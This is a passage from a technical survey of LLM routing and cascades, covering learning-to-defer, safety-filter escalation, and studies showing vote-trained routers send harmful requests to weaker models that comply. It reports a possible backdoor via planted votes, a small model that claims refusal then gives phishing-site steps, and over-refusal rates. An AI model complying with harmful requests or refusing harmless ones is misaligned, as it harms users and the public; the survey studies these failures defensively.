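Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the orders differ, using image classifiers instead of language models. In the first, the larger model was a specialist trained on dogs and only a few other images. A confidence threshold sent it any image on which the small model had low confidence, including many that the specialist classified even less accurately. In the second, the team gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 categories. The small model had low confidence on these images, but the larger one was no more accurate, so escalating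 them used up the deferral budget without improving accuracy. In the third, most categories had only 50 training images each, while the rest had 500. The larger model was better at classifying the rare categories, but the small model's confidence didn't reflect this.

Language models face similar conditions. A server might run a model specialised in medicine or law, some questions have no clear answer, and users may start asking about subjects that were rare in the training data.

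The remedy is to train a small program to predict the gain from deferring. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained one on the small model's output probabilities, with a target of 1 when only the larger model was right, −1 when only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. It beat the confidence threshold in all three situations. In ordinary conditions it helped little or not at all, and it could do harm. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other images, its errors became harder to predict, and the program fitted its training examples well but failed on new ones.

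A second model can be useful even if it isn't better overall. Hao and colleagues, whose system uses calibrated confidence to estimate the gain, also paired large models of similar ability, and some pairs were more accurate than either model alone.

### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training a model to take account of whoever receives the cases it passes on. Training tries to reduce a penalty, called the system's loss, which for each case is the model's own loss if it answers and the other decision-maker's loss if it passes. Replacing the decision-maker's loss with a constant gives the older method of learning to reject, which, like Chow's rule, assumes that the loss from passing is the same for every case.

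Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass patients to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass those patients on. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should pass on fewer patients from that group.

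Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the idea into a loss function that standard training methods can use. Their model has a fixed list of possible answers and one extra option, "defer". It assigns each a probability *q*, and all these probabilities add up to 1. For one training example with the correct answer *y*, the loss is:

loss = −log *q*(*y*) − *e* × log *q*(defer)

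The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. In the second term, *e* is 1 if the expert got this example right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the second term is zero and the model just learns the answer. When the expert was right, both terms count, and the model has to divide its probability between answering and deferring.

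Over many examples, the loss is lowest when:

*q*(answer) = P(answer is correct) / (1 + P(expert right))

*q*(defer) = P(expert right) / (1 + P(expert right))

The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the highest value exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Suppose a case has two possible answers, with probabilities of 70% and 30%:

| Expert right | q(first answer) | q(second answer) | q(defer) | Decision |
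|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.44 | Defer |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Give the first answer |

The model is 70% sure in both rows, so only the expert's reliability changes the decision. A developer can also multiply the first term by a number below 1 on examples the expert gets right, so that training focuses on the ones the expert gets wrong.

Training a model jointly with its deferral rule matters most when the model has little capacity. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, one of which an expert classifies perfectly. A simple model trained alone on both groups does badly on each. Trained together with the deferral rule, it can defer on the expert's group and learn the other one properly. A phone model could likewise avoid using its few parameters on requests it will always escalate.

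The proof that the 2020 loss leads to the best decisions assumes a model that can represent any function, which no small model can. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a loss that guarantees, even for limited models, that training will find a combination of model and deferral rule that makes no errors, if one is available. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the 2020 loss lacks this guarantee, and no one had proved whether the 2023 loss also leads to the best decisions when the model can represent any function.

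Later theory covers deferral to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) allows both people and existing models as experts. In its two-stage version, the first model is already trained and developers train only the deferral rule. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) drops the extra "defer" option and estimates separately how likely the model and each expert are to be right. Both changes suit language models, because few developers can retrain the models they use and a written reply has no fixed list of answers to which "defer" could be added.

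### What a second model adds

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) measured how much accuracy language-model cascades gain. The study used eight models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, and five benchmarks: MMLU, SimpleQA, TriviaQA (trivia questions), MATH (competition problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). All the models ran on servers, so the study measured cost by the price of tokens.

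For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half of the questions to find the best single model, the best pair of models and the best longer cascade, along with their thresholds. Bouchard then tested these choices on the other half and repeated the procedure with 50 random splits. The procedure was run separately with each of nine scores for deciding when to escalate. Depending on the score and the benchmark, pairs were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget.

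That comparison makes the cascade look better than it is. A single model often leaves much of the budget unspent because the next better model costs too much. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per thousand questions and gets 60% right, a strong one costs $10 and gets 80% right, and the budget is $5.50. The best affordable single model scores 60%. A cascade that runs the cheap model on every question and escalates 45% of them at random costs $5.50 and scores 69%, even though it has no information about which answers are wrong.

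In Bouchard's tests with one of the standard confidence scores, pairs spent more than single models by an average of 35 to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark. The largest accuracy gain, 8.2 points on SimpleQA, came with the largest extra spending. On that benchmark, low confidence was no better than chance at identifying the questions that only the stronger model would answer correctly (AUROC 0.49). This is an average over many pairs of models, and the pairs that the search chose may have done better. Still, most of the SimpleQA gain probably came from spending the part of the budget that single models left unused. On TriviaQA the same AUROC was 0.76, so the score did help choose which questions to send to the stronger model.

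### Own errors and shared difficulty

Random escalation is a stricter baseline, and Bouchard derives an exact formula for how far a score improves on it. For two models, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all possible escalation rates, is:

average gain = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × (*A*₁ − ½) − *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) × (*A*₂ − ½)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. *A*₁ is the AUROC of the small model's score for its own answers, and *A*₂ measures how well that same score separates the questions the large model gets right from those it gets wrong. A higher *A*₂ hurts the cascade, because more of the low-scoring questions passed to the large model are ones it will also get wrong.

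In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the small model gets 60% right and the large one 75%. The score takes only two values, high for half of the questions and low for the other half, and the system breaks ties at random. The two columns describe different scores:

| | Score tracks the small model's own weaknesses | Score tracks shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right, high half / low half | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% |
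| Large model right, high half / low half | 75% / 75% | 90% / 60% |
| A₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A₂ | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average gain over random escalation | 5.0 points | 1.25 points |
| Right answers if the low half is escalated | 775 | 700 |

Escalating 500 questions at random would give 675 right answers. The score that tracks shared difficulty therefore adds only 25 right answers over random escalation, a quarter of what the other score adds. A developer who tested only the small model would see no difference between the two scores.

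Bouchard confirmed the effect with simulated scores that all predicted the small model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.90. When the scores reflected only that model's errors, the cascade beat random escalation by 3.2 to 5.7 points. When they reflected difficulty shared by both models as much as the simulation allowed, the advantage fell to 2.0 points on TriviaQA and 1.4 on MMLU, and the cascade did slightly worse than random escalation on MATH, SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench. A high AUROC therefore does not prove that a cascade escalates the right requests.

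Shared difficulty also helps explain why longer cascades add so little. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The search often selected longer cascades because they did better on the tuning questions, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. Overfitting is only part of the reason, because a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same questions with a standard score.

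A third model did help on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points, when the scores were simulated to have an AUROC of 0.90 and to track only each model's own errors. The real scores had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80. A system with a phone, a nearby server and a data centre may still need the middle tier for speed or privacy, but these results give little reason to expect that tier to improve answers at the same cost.

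### Training a score on benefit

A developer can train a score to predict the gain from deferring directly. Bouchard compared this with training a score to predict whether the current model is right. Each kind of score had two versions, one using summaries of the token probabilities and the other using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text of the prompt and answer. The table shows how many points a pair of models gained over the best single model. The untrained score measures how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens, averaged over the answer.

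| Benchmark | Untrained score | Token probabilities, trained on correctness | Token probabilities, trained on benefit | Embedding, trained on correctness | Embedding, trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

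Training on benefit improved the embedding score by about 1.5 points on average and the token-probability score by about 0.3. But the benefit-trained scores averaged 5.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the untrained score, so a developer who can read the small model's token probabilities may gain little from collecting graded answers from both models.

The benefit-trained embedding also generalised badly to longer cascades. Adding a third model lowered its accuracy on every benchmark, including a drop of 2.2 points on SimpleQA. It needs a separate predictor for each hand-over between models, which gives it more chances to overfit, as Jitkrittum and colleagues had warned.

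### SafeRoute: when a small safety filter needs help

Many AI products use a separate language model as a filter to block harmful prompts or replies. A small filter is cheaper but makes more errors. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict when Llama Guard 3, a filter with 1 billion parameters, would be wrong and a larger filter right. A filter that small could run on a phone, though this one ran on a data-centre processor. The figures below come from the team's rerun of every experiment after correcting a formatting error in the small filter's input.

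The training data came from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and replies labelled for harm. Lee and colleagues ran both filters on each example and labelled it 1 if only the larger filter was right and 0 otherwise. In one example, a user asked how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small filter classified the exchange as harmful, while the larger one, with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified it as safe, so the label was 1.

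Such cases are rare. In the WildGuardMix test of replies, an oracle would need the larger filter for only 89 of 1,689 examples (5.27%). A program trained on data this unbalanced could score well by never escalating, much like the collapsed routers in Garg and Sagtani's study. To prevent this, the team had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example, labelled them by running both filters again, and trained on roughly equal numbers of each label.

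The program reads the small filter's internal state, which the filter computes anyway. When the team instead had the program use a separate language model to read the text, it overfitted severely. This suggests that it is hard to predict from a text's wording alone where the small filter will fail.

The usual measure for filters, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags):

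F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard as the larger filter. Only the first two rows use the same collection as the training data.

| Test set | F1, small filter | F1, large filter | F1, SafeRoute | F1, oracle | Recall, small filter | Recall, SafeRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, replies | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.731 | 0.815 | 66.3% | 64.5% |
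| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.841 | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| ToxicChat | 0.311 | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.614 | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.667 | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.858 | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| XSTest | 0.844 | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.932 | 83.3% | about 84% |
| HarmBench | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.884 | 85.7% | 89.7% |

SafeRoute beat the small filter on all four unfamiliar datasets and the large filter on two of them. On average, it sent 19.7% of examples to the large filter and matched that filter's F1. On the WildGuardMix prompts, it took half as long as running the large filter on every prompt.

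However, F1 can improve even when a filter lets more harmful text through. On the WildGuardMix replies, the small filter missed about 95 of 282 harmful examples and wrongly flagged about 89 safe ones. SafeRoute missed about 100 and wrongly flagged only about 34, so its better score came entirely from fewer false alarms. The larger filter caused the extra misses. Although it was more accurate overall, it had lower recall than the small one on four of the six test sets.

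Using a different larger filter, IBM's Granite Guardian, which flags more, reversed the effect. SafeRoute's recall on the WildGuardMix prompts rose to 87.0%. It missed about 98 of 754 harmful prompts, compared with 234 for the small filter alone, and raised a similar number of false alarms. A developer who wants escalation to stop more harm should check the larger filter's recall before training a router. The training label could also give more weight to harmful texts that only the larger filter catches, since SafeRoute treats those the same as false alarms.

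Lee and colleagues also compared their program with a rule that escalates whenever the small filter is uncertain. Their program had an average F1 of 0.50 at identifying the examples that only the larger filter gets right, compared with 0.35 for the uncertainty rule. Part of this lead may come from the team's use of one fixed uncertainty threshold throughout. Temperature scaling lowered the rule's score to 0.26 without changing the ranking of examples, so the score depends on the threshold, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

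*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* applies the same idea to a longer series of filters, each more capable and more expensive than the last.

### A person as the last tier

Some requests are too hard for any model, and escalating them from a small model to a large one only adds cost. A cascade can end with a person who handles these requests. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) designed such a cascade in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, with a small model, a large model and a human expert, and tested it on science and medical exam questions. One version used Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In most cases the cascade was more accurate than a single model and cost less.

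The system aims to minimise:

P(wrong answer given) + λ₁ × expected computing cost + λ₂ × P(sent to a person)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much computing and the expert's time count compared with an error. All errors count equally in this formula, but the best tier can depend on how harmful an error would be. Suppose the small model has a 50% chance of answering a question about medicines correctly, the large model 85% and a pharmacist 97%. A call to the large model costs 0.01 and the pharmacist's time costs 0.20, in units of the harm from a minor error. The expected cost of each choice is the chance of an error times its harm, plus the cost of the call:

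| Who answers | Expected cost if an error does 1 unit of harm | Expected cost if an error does 10 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Large model | 0.16 | 1.51 |
| Pharmacist | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The large model is the best choice for a minor question and the pharmacist is the best choice for a serious one, even though the accuracy of each option is the same for both questions.

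Fanconi and van der Schaar's system estimates the chance that each answer is right and the uncertainty of that estimate. A low chance sends the request from the small model to the large one, while high uncertainty at either stage sends it to the expert. As written, the rule gives the user the large model's answer whenever the uncertainty is low enough, even if the estimated chance of it being right is only 10%. Setting a minimum chance for the large model's answers would fix this.

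The fixed penalty λ₂ also assumes, as Chow's rule does, that the last tier is equally good at everything. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were biased or whose accuracy varied between groups of people, and found that a model trained to defer could still make the system more accurate or fairer. Training such a model requires records of how the decision-makers have performed on different kinds of case, which a new service won't have.

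Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade can keep learning after launch. Each time it consults the expert, it adds the expert's answer to its data and adjusts its thresholds. But it learns the correct answer only for requests it sent to the expert. If the small model gives a confident wrong answer about a medicine, nobody corrects it, so the thresholds never reflect the error. To catch such errors, the expert could also check a random sample of the answers the models gave on their own. If 5% of those answers are wrong, checking 20 a day would reveal about one error a day.

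## Harmful requests: which model receives them

Routers and cascades usually look for the model whose answer will satisfy the user. That model is the wrong choice when someone asks for help with mail fraud, because the right response is a refusal. Unlike SafeRoute, which chooses the filter that checks a text for harm, an ordinary router chooses the model that answers, so it can determine whether a harmful request succeeds.

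### Fifty harmful requests

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested this in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* with DSC, a benchmark that sorts requests by type. Many of its programming, arithmetic and translation requests are deliberately easy, such as sorting a list of three numbers, so the weaker model should handle them as well as the stronger one. The safety part has 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection.

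The team tested three of the routers that Ong and colleagues trained for RouteLLM. One uses matrix factorisation, which represents each model and each request as a list of numbers and combines the lists into a score. Another uses BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, and the third uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For the harmful requests, the routers chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. The table shows the share of each type that went to the stronger model, and includes two commercial routers from Amazon.

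| Router | Simple programming | Simple arithmetic | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 93.8% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama | 92% | 100% | 97.9% | 55% | 48% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% | 48.9% | 55% | 50% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 65.3% | 75% | 69.3% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 79.5% | 70% | 10% |

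The matrix-factorisation router sent all the simple arithmetic to GPT-4o but only two of the 50 harmful requests (a chart in the same paper implies one). The BERT router sent four of the harmful requests to GPT-4o. The sample is small, but by the Clopper-Pearson method the true shares are unlikely to exceed about 14% for the matrix-factorisation router and 19% for the BERT router. The Llama router did about as well as random choice on harmful requests, but it also sent all the simple arithmetic to GPT-4o.

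Kassem and colleagues conclude that these routers react to the type of request instead of its difficulty, as Wang and colleagues later found with most commercial routers. With arithmetic, this only wastes money. With harmful requests, it can determine whether the user gets help. According to a judging model, Mistral complied with all 50 harmful requests, while GPT-4o complied with none in their original form. At those rates, the routers would produce these numbers of harmful answers:

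| Who answers | Harmful answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 0 |
| Random choice | 25 |
| Llama router | 26 |
| BERT router | 46 |
| Matrix-factorisation router | 48 |
| Mistral only | 50 |

If a refusal counts as the right answer, each of these harmful answers is a missed escalation. But GPT-4o itself complied 60% of the time in the study's hardest test setting, so escalation would reduce the harm without eliminating it. The wording of a request can also change which model a router chooses, which makes routing a poor substitute for a safety filter.

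The benchmark also includes 200 requests with personal details, which the matrix-factorisation router divided fairly evenly between the two models. Kassem and colleagues found nothing concerning in this. But if the weaker model were on a phone, roughly half of those requests would leave the device, because the router wasn't trained to keep personal details there.

### Why votes favour the model that complies

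Ong and colleagues trained the RouteLLM routers on the 80,000 Chatbot Arena votes and about 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged. The training data included the requests and the winners but not the answers, so the data do not show whether the weaker model won because the stronger one refused.

Refusals lose most user votes in Chatbot Arena, according to *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which used a trained classifier to identify refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons. The paper distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price.

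| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal, all requests | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal, requests flagged by a moderation tool | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Ethical refusal, requests flagged as illicit | 15% | 34% | 51% |

Voters preferred an ethical refusal to a normal answer only 4% of the time. They were more forgiving when the request was plainly illicit, but refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won.

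Suppose the stronger model refuses illicit requests, and a RouteLLM router trained on votes like these predicts that this model wins about 15% of comparisons on illicit requests and 36% on ordinary ones. If the router chose the stronger model whenever its predicted chance of winning was at least 25%, the ordinary requests would go to the stronger model and the illicit ones to the weaker model. Lowering the threshold to 10% would send the stronger model the illicit requests too, but also nearly everything else, which defeats the purpose of having a router.

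Kassem and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in the training data. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled training examples. The researchers suggest that someone could create a backdoor by planting votes that steer certain requests to the weaker model. But voters who dislike refusals could produce the same pattern without meaning to.

Other evidence complicates the explanation. GPT-4 supplied more of the comparisons than people did, and *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than people do. GPT-4's comparisons should therefore have weakened the bias. The weaker group in the human votes also included Llama-2-70b-chat. A smaller model from that family refused 68% of risky requests in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026). If the 70-billion-parameter version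 refused as often, votes against it would have trained the router to send harmful requests to the stronger group. The votes are still the most likely cause, but retraining a router without the comparisons that involve refusals would be a better test.

Voters are right to reject some refusals. About 70% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were responses to requests that the moderation tool hadn't flagged, including requests involving light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. A router trained only on which response won can't distinguish useful feedback, such as a vote against refusing a joke, from a vote against refusing to help with fraud.

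Other measures of user satisfaction can create the same bias. Kireyev compared what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one, to estimate how much a refusal reduced the chance that they would send another message. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, seven showed a reduction of 3 to 17 percentage points and six showed no clear effect. Training a router to keep people talking could therefore also train it to avoid models that refuse.

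The simplest remedy is to remove comparisons in which either model refused, and to decide separately which model receives harmful requests. Better refusals would also help. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of 480 people by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, found that giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals also won more votes.

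### Amazon's routers and older models

The two Amazon routers differed widely in how often they sent harmful requests to the larger model. The router for Meta's models sent 69.3% to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the rest to the 8-billion-parameter version. (That percentage is impossible with 50 requests, but 34 out of 49 would come close.) The router for Anthropic's models sent 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

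Escalating only 10% of harmful requests may have been harmless, though it looks as bad as the BERT router's 8%. Kassem and colleagues don't report how often Haiku complied. If it refused as reliably as Sonnet, keeping harmful requests on the cheaper model would be sensible, because a refusal from the larger model costs more and doesn't protect people any better. The share of harmful requests a router escalates is therefore hard to interpret without the harm rates of both models.

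The study also used old models. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then. Newer pairs can be much closer in safety, as the two GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT were in August 2026. The study's numbers therefore don't describe current products, though the test is still a warning about training routers on votes.

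### Are small models less safe?

*SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested four models small enough to run on a phone with 137 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times with its default settings and no further instructions. A classifier counted an answer as harmful only if it was unsafe, addressed the request and gave practical help.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts with at least one harmful answer | Share of all answers that were harmful |
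|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8 billion | 102 of 137 | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 74 of 137 | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 10 of 137 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 8 of 137 | 2.9% |

Gemma and Llama are about the same size, yet Gemma gave harmful answers to more than seven times as many prompts, so a developer can't judge a phone model's safety from its size. Differences in training probably explain most of the gap. The study included no large models, so it can't show whether size also matters.

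Repeated attempts also make a harmful answer more likely. Fewer than half of Qwen's answers were harmful, but three tries got a harmful answer to about three quarters of the prompts. If the model runs on a phone, the provider wouldn't see those attempts.

A program that checked only whether a reply starts with a refusal would have wrongly passed one of Qwen's answers as safe. A user who was jealous of friends' savings asked how to build a fake banking site to steal their passwords. Qwen said it couldn't help with that, then gave instructions for building a website anyway.

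A small model may also look safe only because it is incompetent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared how often Llama models complied with harmful requests and how often their answers were harmful. The two measures agreed less in smaller models. With further training on ordinary instructions, a 1-billion-parameter model complied more often overall, but its answers became less harmful. The researchers suspect that small models' answers are less coherent, which affects how the judging models score them. A model that tries and fails to help a fraudster does little damage, but replacing it with a more capable model that is just as willing would increase the risk.

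A small model's incompetence is some reason to leave harmful requests with it, since a bad plan for a cyberattack is less useful than a good one. The argument is weaker for abusive messages or simple scams, which take little skill to write. It fails for someone in distress who asks about self-harm, because an incoherent answer can still hurt that person.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused everything would give no harmful answers, but it would be useless. Llama and DeepSeek, the two safest models in *SafeTune*, often flatly refused when a safe and helpful answer was possible. If someone asks how to get into a friend's account, for example, a model could suggest asking the friend for access.

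Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two safety-trained versions of it. The original refused 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. These rates would be lower in ordinary use, but a router that sends suspicious requests to a cautious model would send it many requests like these.

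Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety either. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Developers therefore need to test for both failures. They don't have to accept one to avoid the other, since other models did well on both measures.

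### Routing by predicted harm

Since models differ so much, a router could predict how likely each one is to give a harmful answer to a request and pick the safest. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested such routers on published results from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. Their main dataset contains 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. An answer counts as harmful if either of two judging models labeled it harmful.

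For each model, a simple classifier reads the words of the request and predicts the chance of a harmful answer. The router then gives each model a score and picks the model with the lowest:

score = λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted harm

If λ is 1, the router uses only the predictions for the current request. If λ is 0, it uses only each model's average, so it always picks the same model. In a hypothetical example, model A has a predicted harm of 30% on a request and 10% on average, while model B has 20% on the request and 25% on average. The router picks B if λ is above 0.6 and A if it is below. Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ using the training data.

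A developer's obvious alternative is to send every request to one fixed model, the one with the lowest overall harm. A router is worthwhile only if it does better than this. Comparing the two is simple, because they can differ only on requests that the router sends to some other model. Bhatti and Vaddina call the share of such requests the deferral rate:

excess harm = deferral rate × (harm from the router's choices − harm from the fixed model)

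Both harm rates in the brackets cover only the deferred requests. Suppose a router defers 10% of requests, and the models it chooses give harmful answers to 20% of them, while the fixed model would have given harmful answers to 30%. The excess harm is 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.01, so the router lowers overall harm by one percentage point. If the chosen models gave harmful answers to 40%, the router would raise overall harm by one point. Even a router cautious enough to avoid every harmful answer on these requests could lower overall harm by only three points.

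### Choosing the fixed model fairly

The result depends on how the researcher chooses the fixed model. *LLMRouterBench* picks the single model that scored best on the test. No developer could do this, because it requires knowing the results in advance. The router has to work without that knowledge, so the comparison favours the fixed model.

Luck accounts for part of the advantage. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 20% of requests in the long run. On a test of 50 requests, one might happen to give 8 harmful answers and the other 12. If the better one is then chosen as the fixed model, its measured harm rate would be 16%, although its long-run rate is still 20%.

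The safest model can depend on the kind of request. The one that is safest on fraud and harassment may not be the safest on copyright, so a developer who has seen results only for fraud and harassment could choose the wrong model for copyright requests. The developer would need results on copyright requests to choose reliably.

Bhatti and Vaddina therefore compared the router with two fixed models, one chosen using the training data and the other in hindsight. They divided the requests in two ways. A random split put every category in both the training and the test data. The other kept whole categories out of training, to imitate new kinds of misuse. The table shows the harm rates for these unfamiliar categories. The first three rows are averages over 200 randomly chosen groups of models.

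| Models available | Fixed model chosen in hindsight | Fixed model chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router did not beat the model chosen in hindsight, but it did modestly better than the one a developer could actually have chosen. With all 44 models, no router could have beaten the hindsight choice, because at least one model gave no harmful answers in each part of the test.

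The results were very different when the categories were familiar:

| | Familiar categories | Unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of choosing the fixed model in hindsight | 0.3 to 3 points | 4.3 to 11.3 points |
| Router's harm compared with the hindsight choice | 1.5 to 3.6 points lower | 3.6 to 8.2 points higher |
| AUROC of the harm predictions | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Test cases in which the router used more than one model | 59% to 100% | 0% to 0.5% |

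The router beat even the fixed model chosen in hindsight on familiar categories, but its predictions were much weaker on unfamiliar ones. A router that relies fully on such predictions would need an AUROC of about 0.79 to match the model chosen from training data when there are two models, and about 0.68 with all 44. Wang and colleagues found a similar drop when predicting difficulty on new kinds of questions. The unfamiliar categories are the more important test because a safety router needs to work on new kinds of misuse.

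### A router that picks one model

With unfamiliar categories, the router almost always chose a single model. In most cases this was the model the developer would have chosen from the training data, so the deferral rate and the excess harm were both zero. The median difference between the router and that fixed model was exactly zero for every number of models.

The router's lower average harm came from the few cases in which it settled on a different model. Choosing a better fixed model accounted for 98% of the average improvement with two models, and all of it with more. The classifier's predictions helped to select one model for all requests, but were almost no help in matching individual requests to models. This resembles the router collapse that Garg and Sagtani observed, except that here settling on one model was reasonable because the predictions were weak.

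A perfect router would choose the safer answer each time. With two models and unfamiliar categories, this would lower harm by about 8 percentage points compared with the training-data choice, whereas the tested router lowered it by 0.7 points.

Relying more heavily on the predictions could increase harm, especially on the most dangerous requests. Bhatti and Vaddina sorted requests by how many models answered them harmfully. The router's departures from the hindsight choice raised harm by about 2 points on requests that few models answered harmfully, and by 33 points on those that most did.

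The size of the hindsight advantage is uncertain. Copyright requests make up about a quarter of the main dataset, and removing them cut the difference between familiar and unfamiliar categories from 4.1 points to 1.1 with two models. The advantage also depends on which model judges the answers. With all 44 models, the hindsight advantage on unfamiliar categories was 11.3 points when either judge could mark an answer as harmful, but only 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. In *LLMRouterBench*'s own results with all 20 of its models, choosing the best model in hindsight made no difference. A fair comparison is still worth making, because it takes little effort and nobody can know beforehand how large the advantage will be.

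For a phone and a server, these results favour a simple rule over a prediction for each request. A filter could identify suspicious requests and send them all to whichever model has the better safety record. The developer should choose that model using categories of misuse left out of the filter's training, because a new kind of misuse may get past the filter and reach the small model anyway. If the server model is safer, the rule also sends some sensitive but innocent messages off the device, so it better suits systems with strong server privacy.

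The record should also include harmless requests. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A tier chosen only for its low harm rate might refuse to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

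## Agent sessions: when a short message authorises a large task

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a calendar, a web browser or a file editor. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. One instruction can lead to dozens of model calls, and a router can pick a different model for each. *AgentFloor* (2026), a study of how well small open models can use tools, points out that many of these calls are short and simple, such as a search or a lookup. So developers have good reason to give some of them to a small model.

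A message's wording may be a poor guide to the work that follows. In *Auto Router v1.97*, Lo gives an example from LiteLLM, which makes a gateway (software that passes an application's requests to models from many providers). A user writes "Make a plan to redesign this component" and then "Yes, go ahead". A router may rate the second message as simple because it is short, although it starts most of the work. The tests of commercial routers on standalone questions couldn't detect this problem.

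### How errors add up over ten steps

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the large model gets each step right 99% of the time and the small model 95%. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chances of finishing the task are:

large model: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

small model: 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A gap of four percentage points per step grows to about 30 points over the whole task. Out of 1,000 tasks, the large model fails on about 96 and the small one on about 401. For tasks of twenty steps, the large model's success rate falls to 82% and the small one's to 36%.

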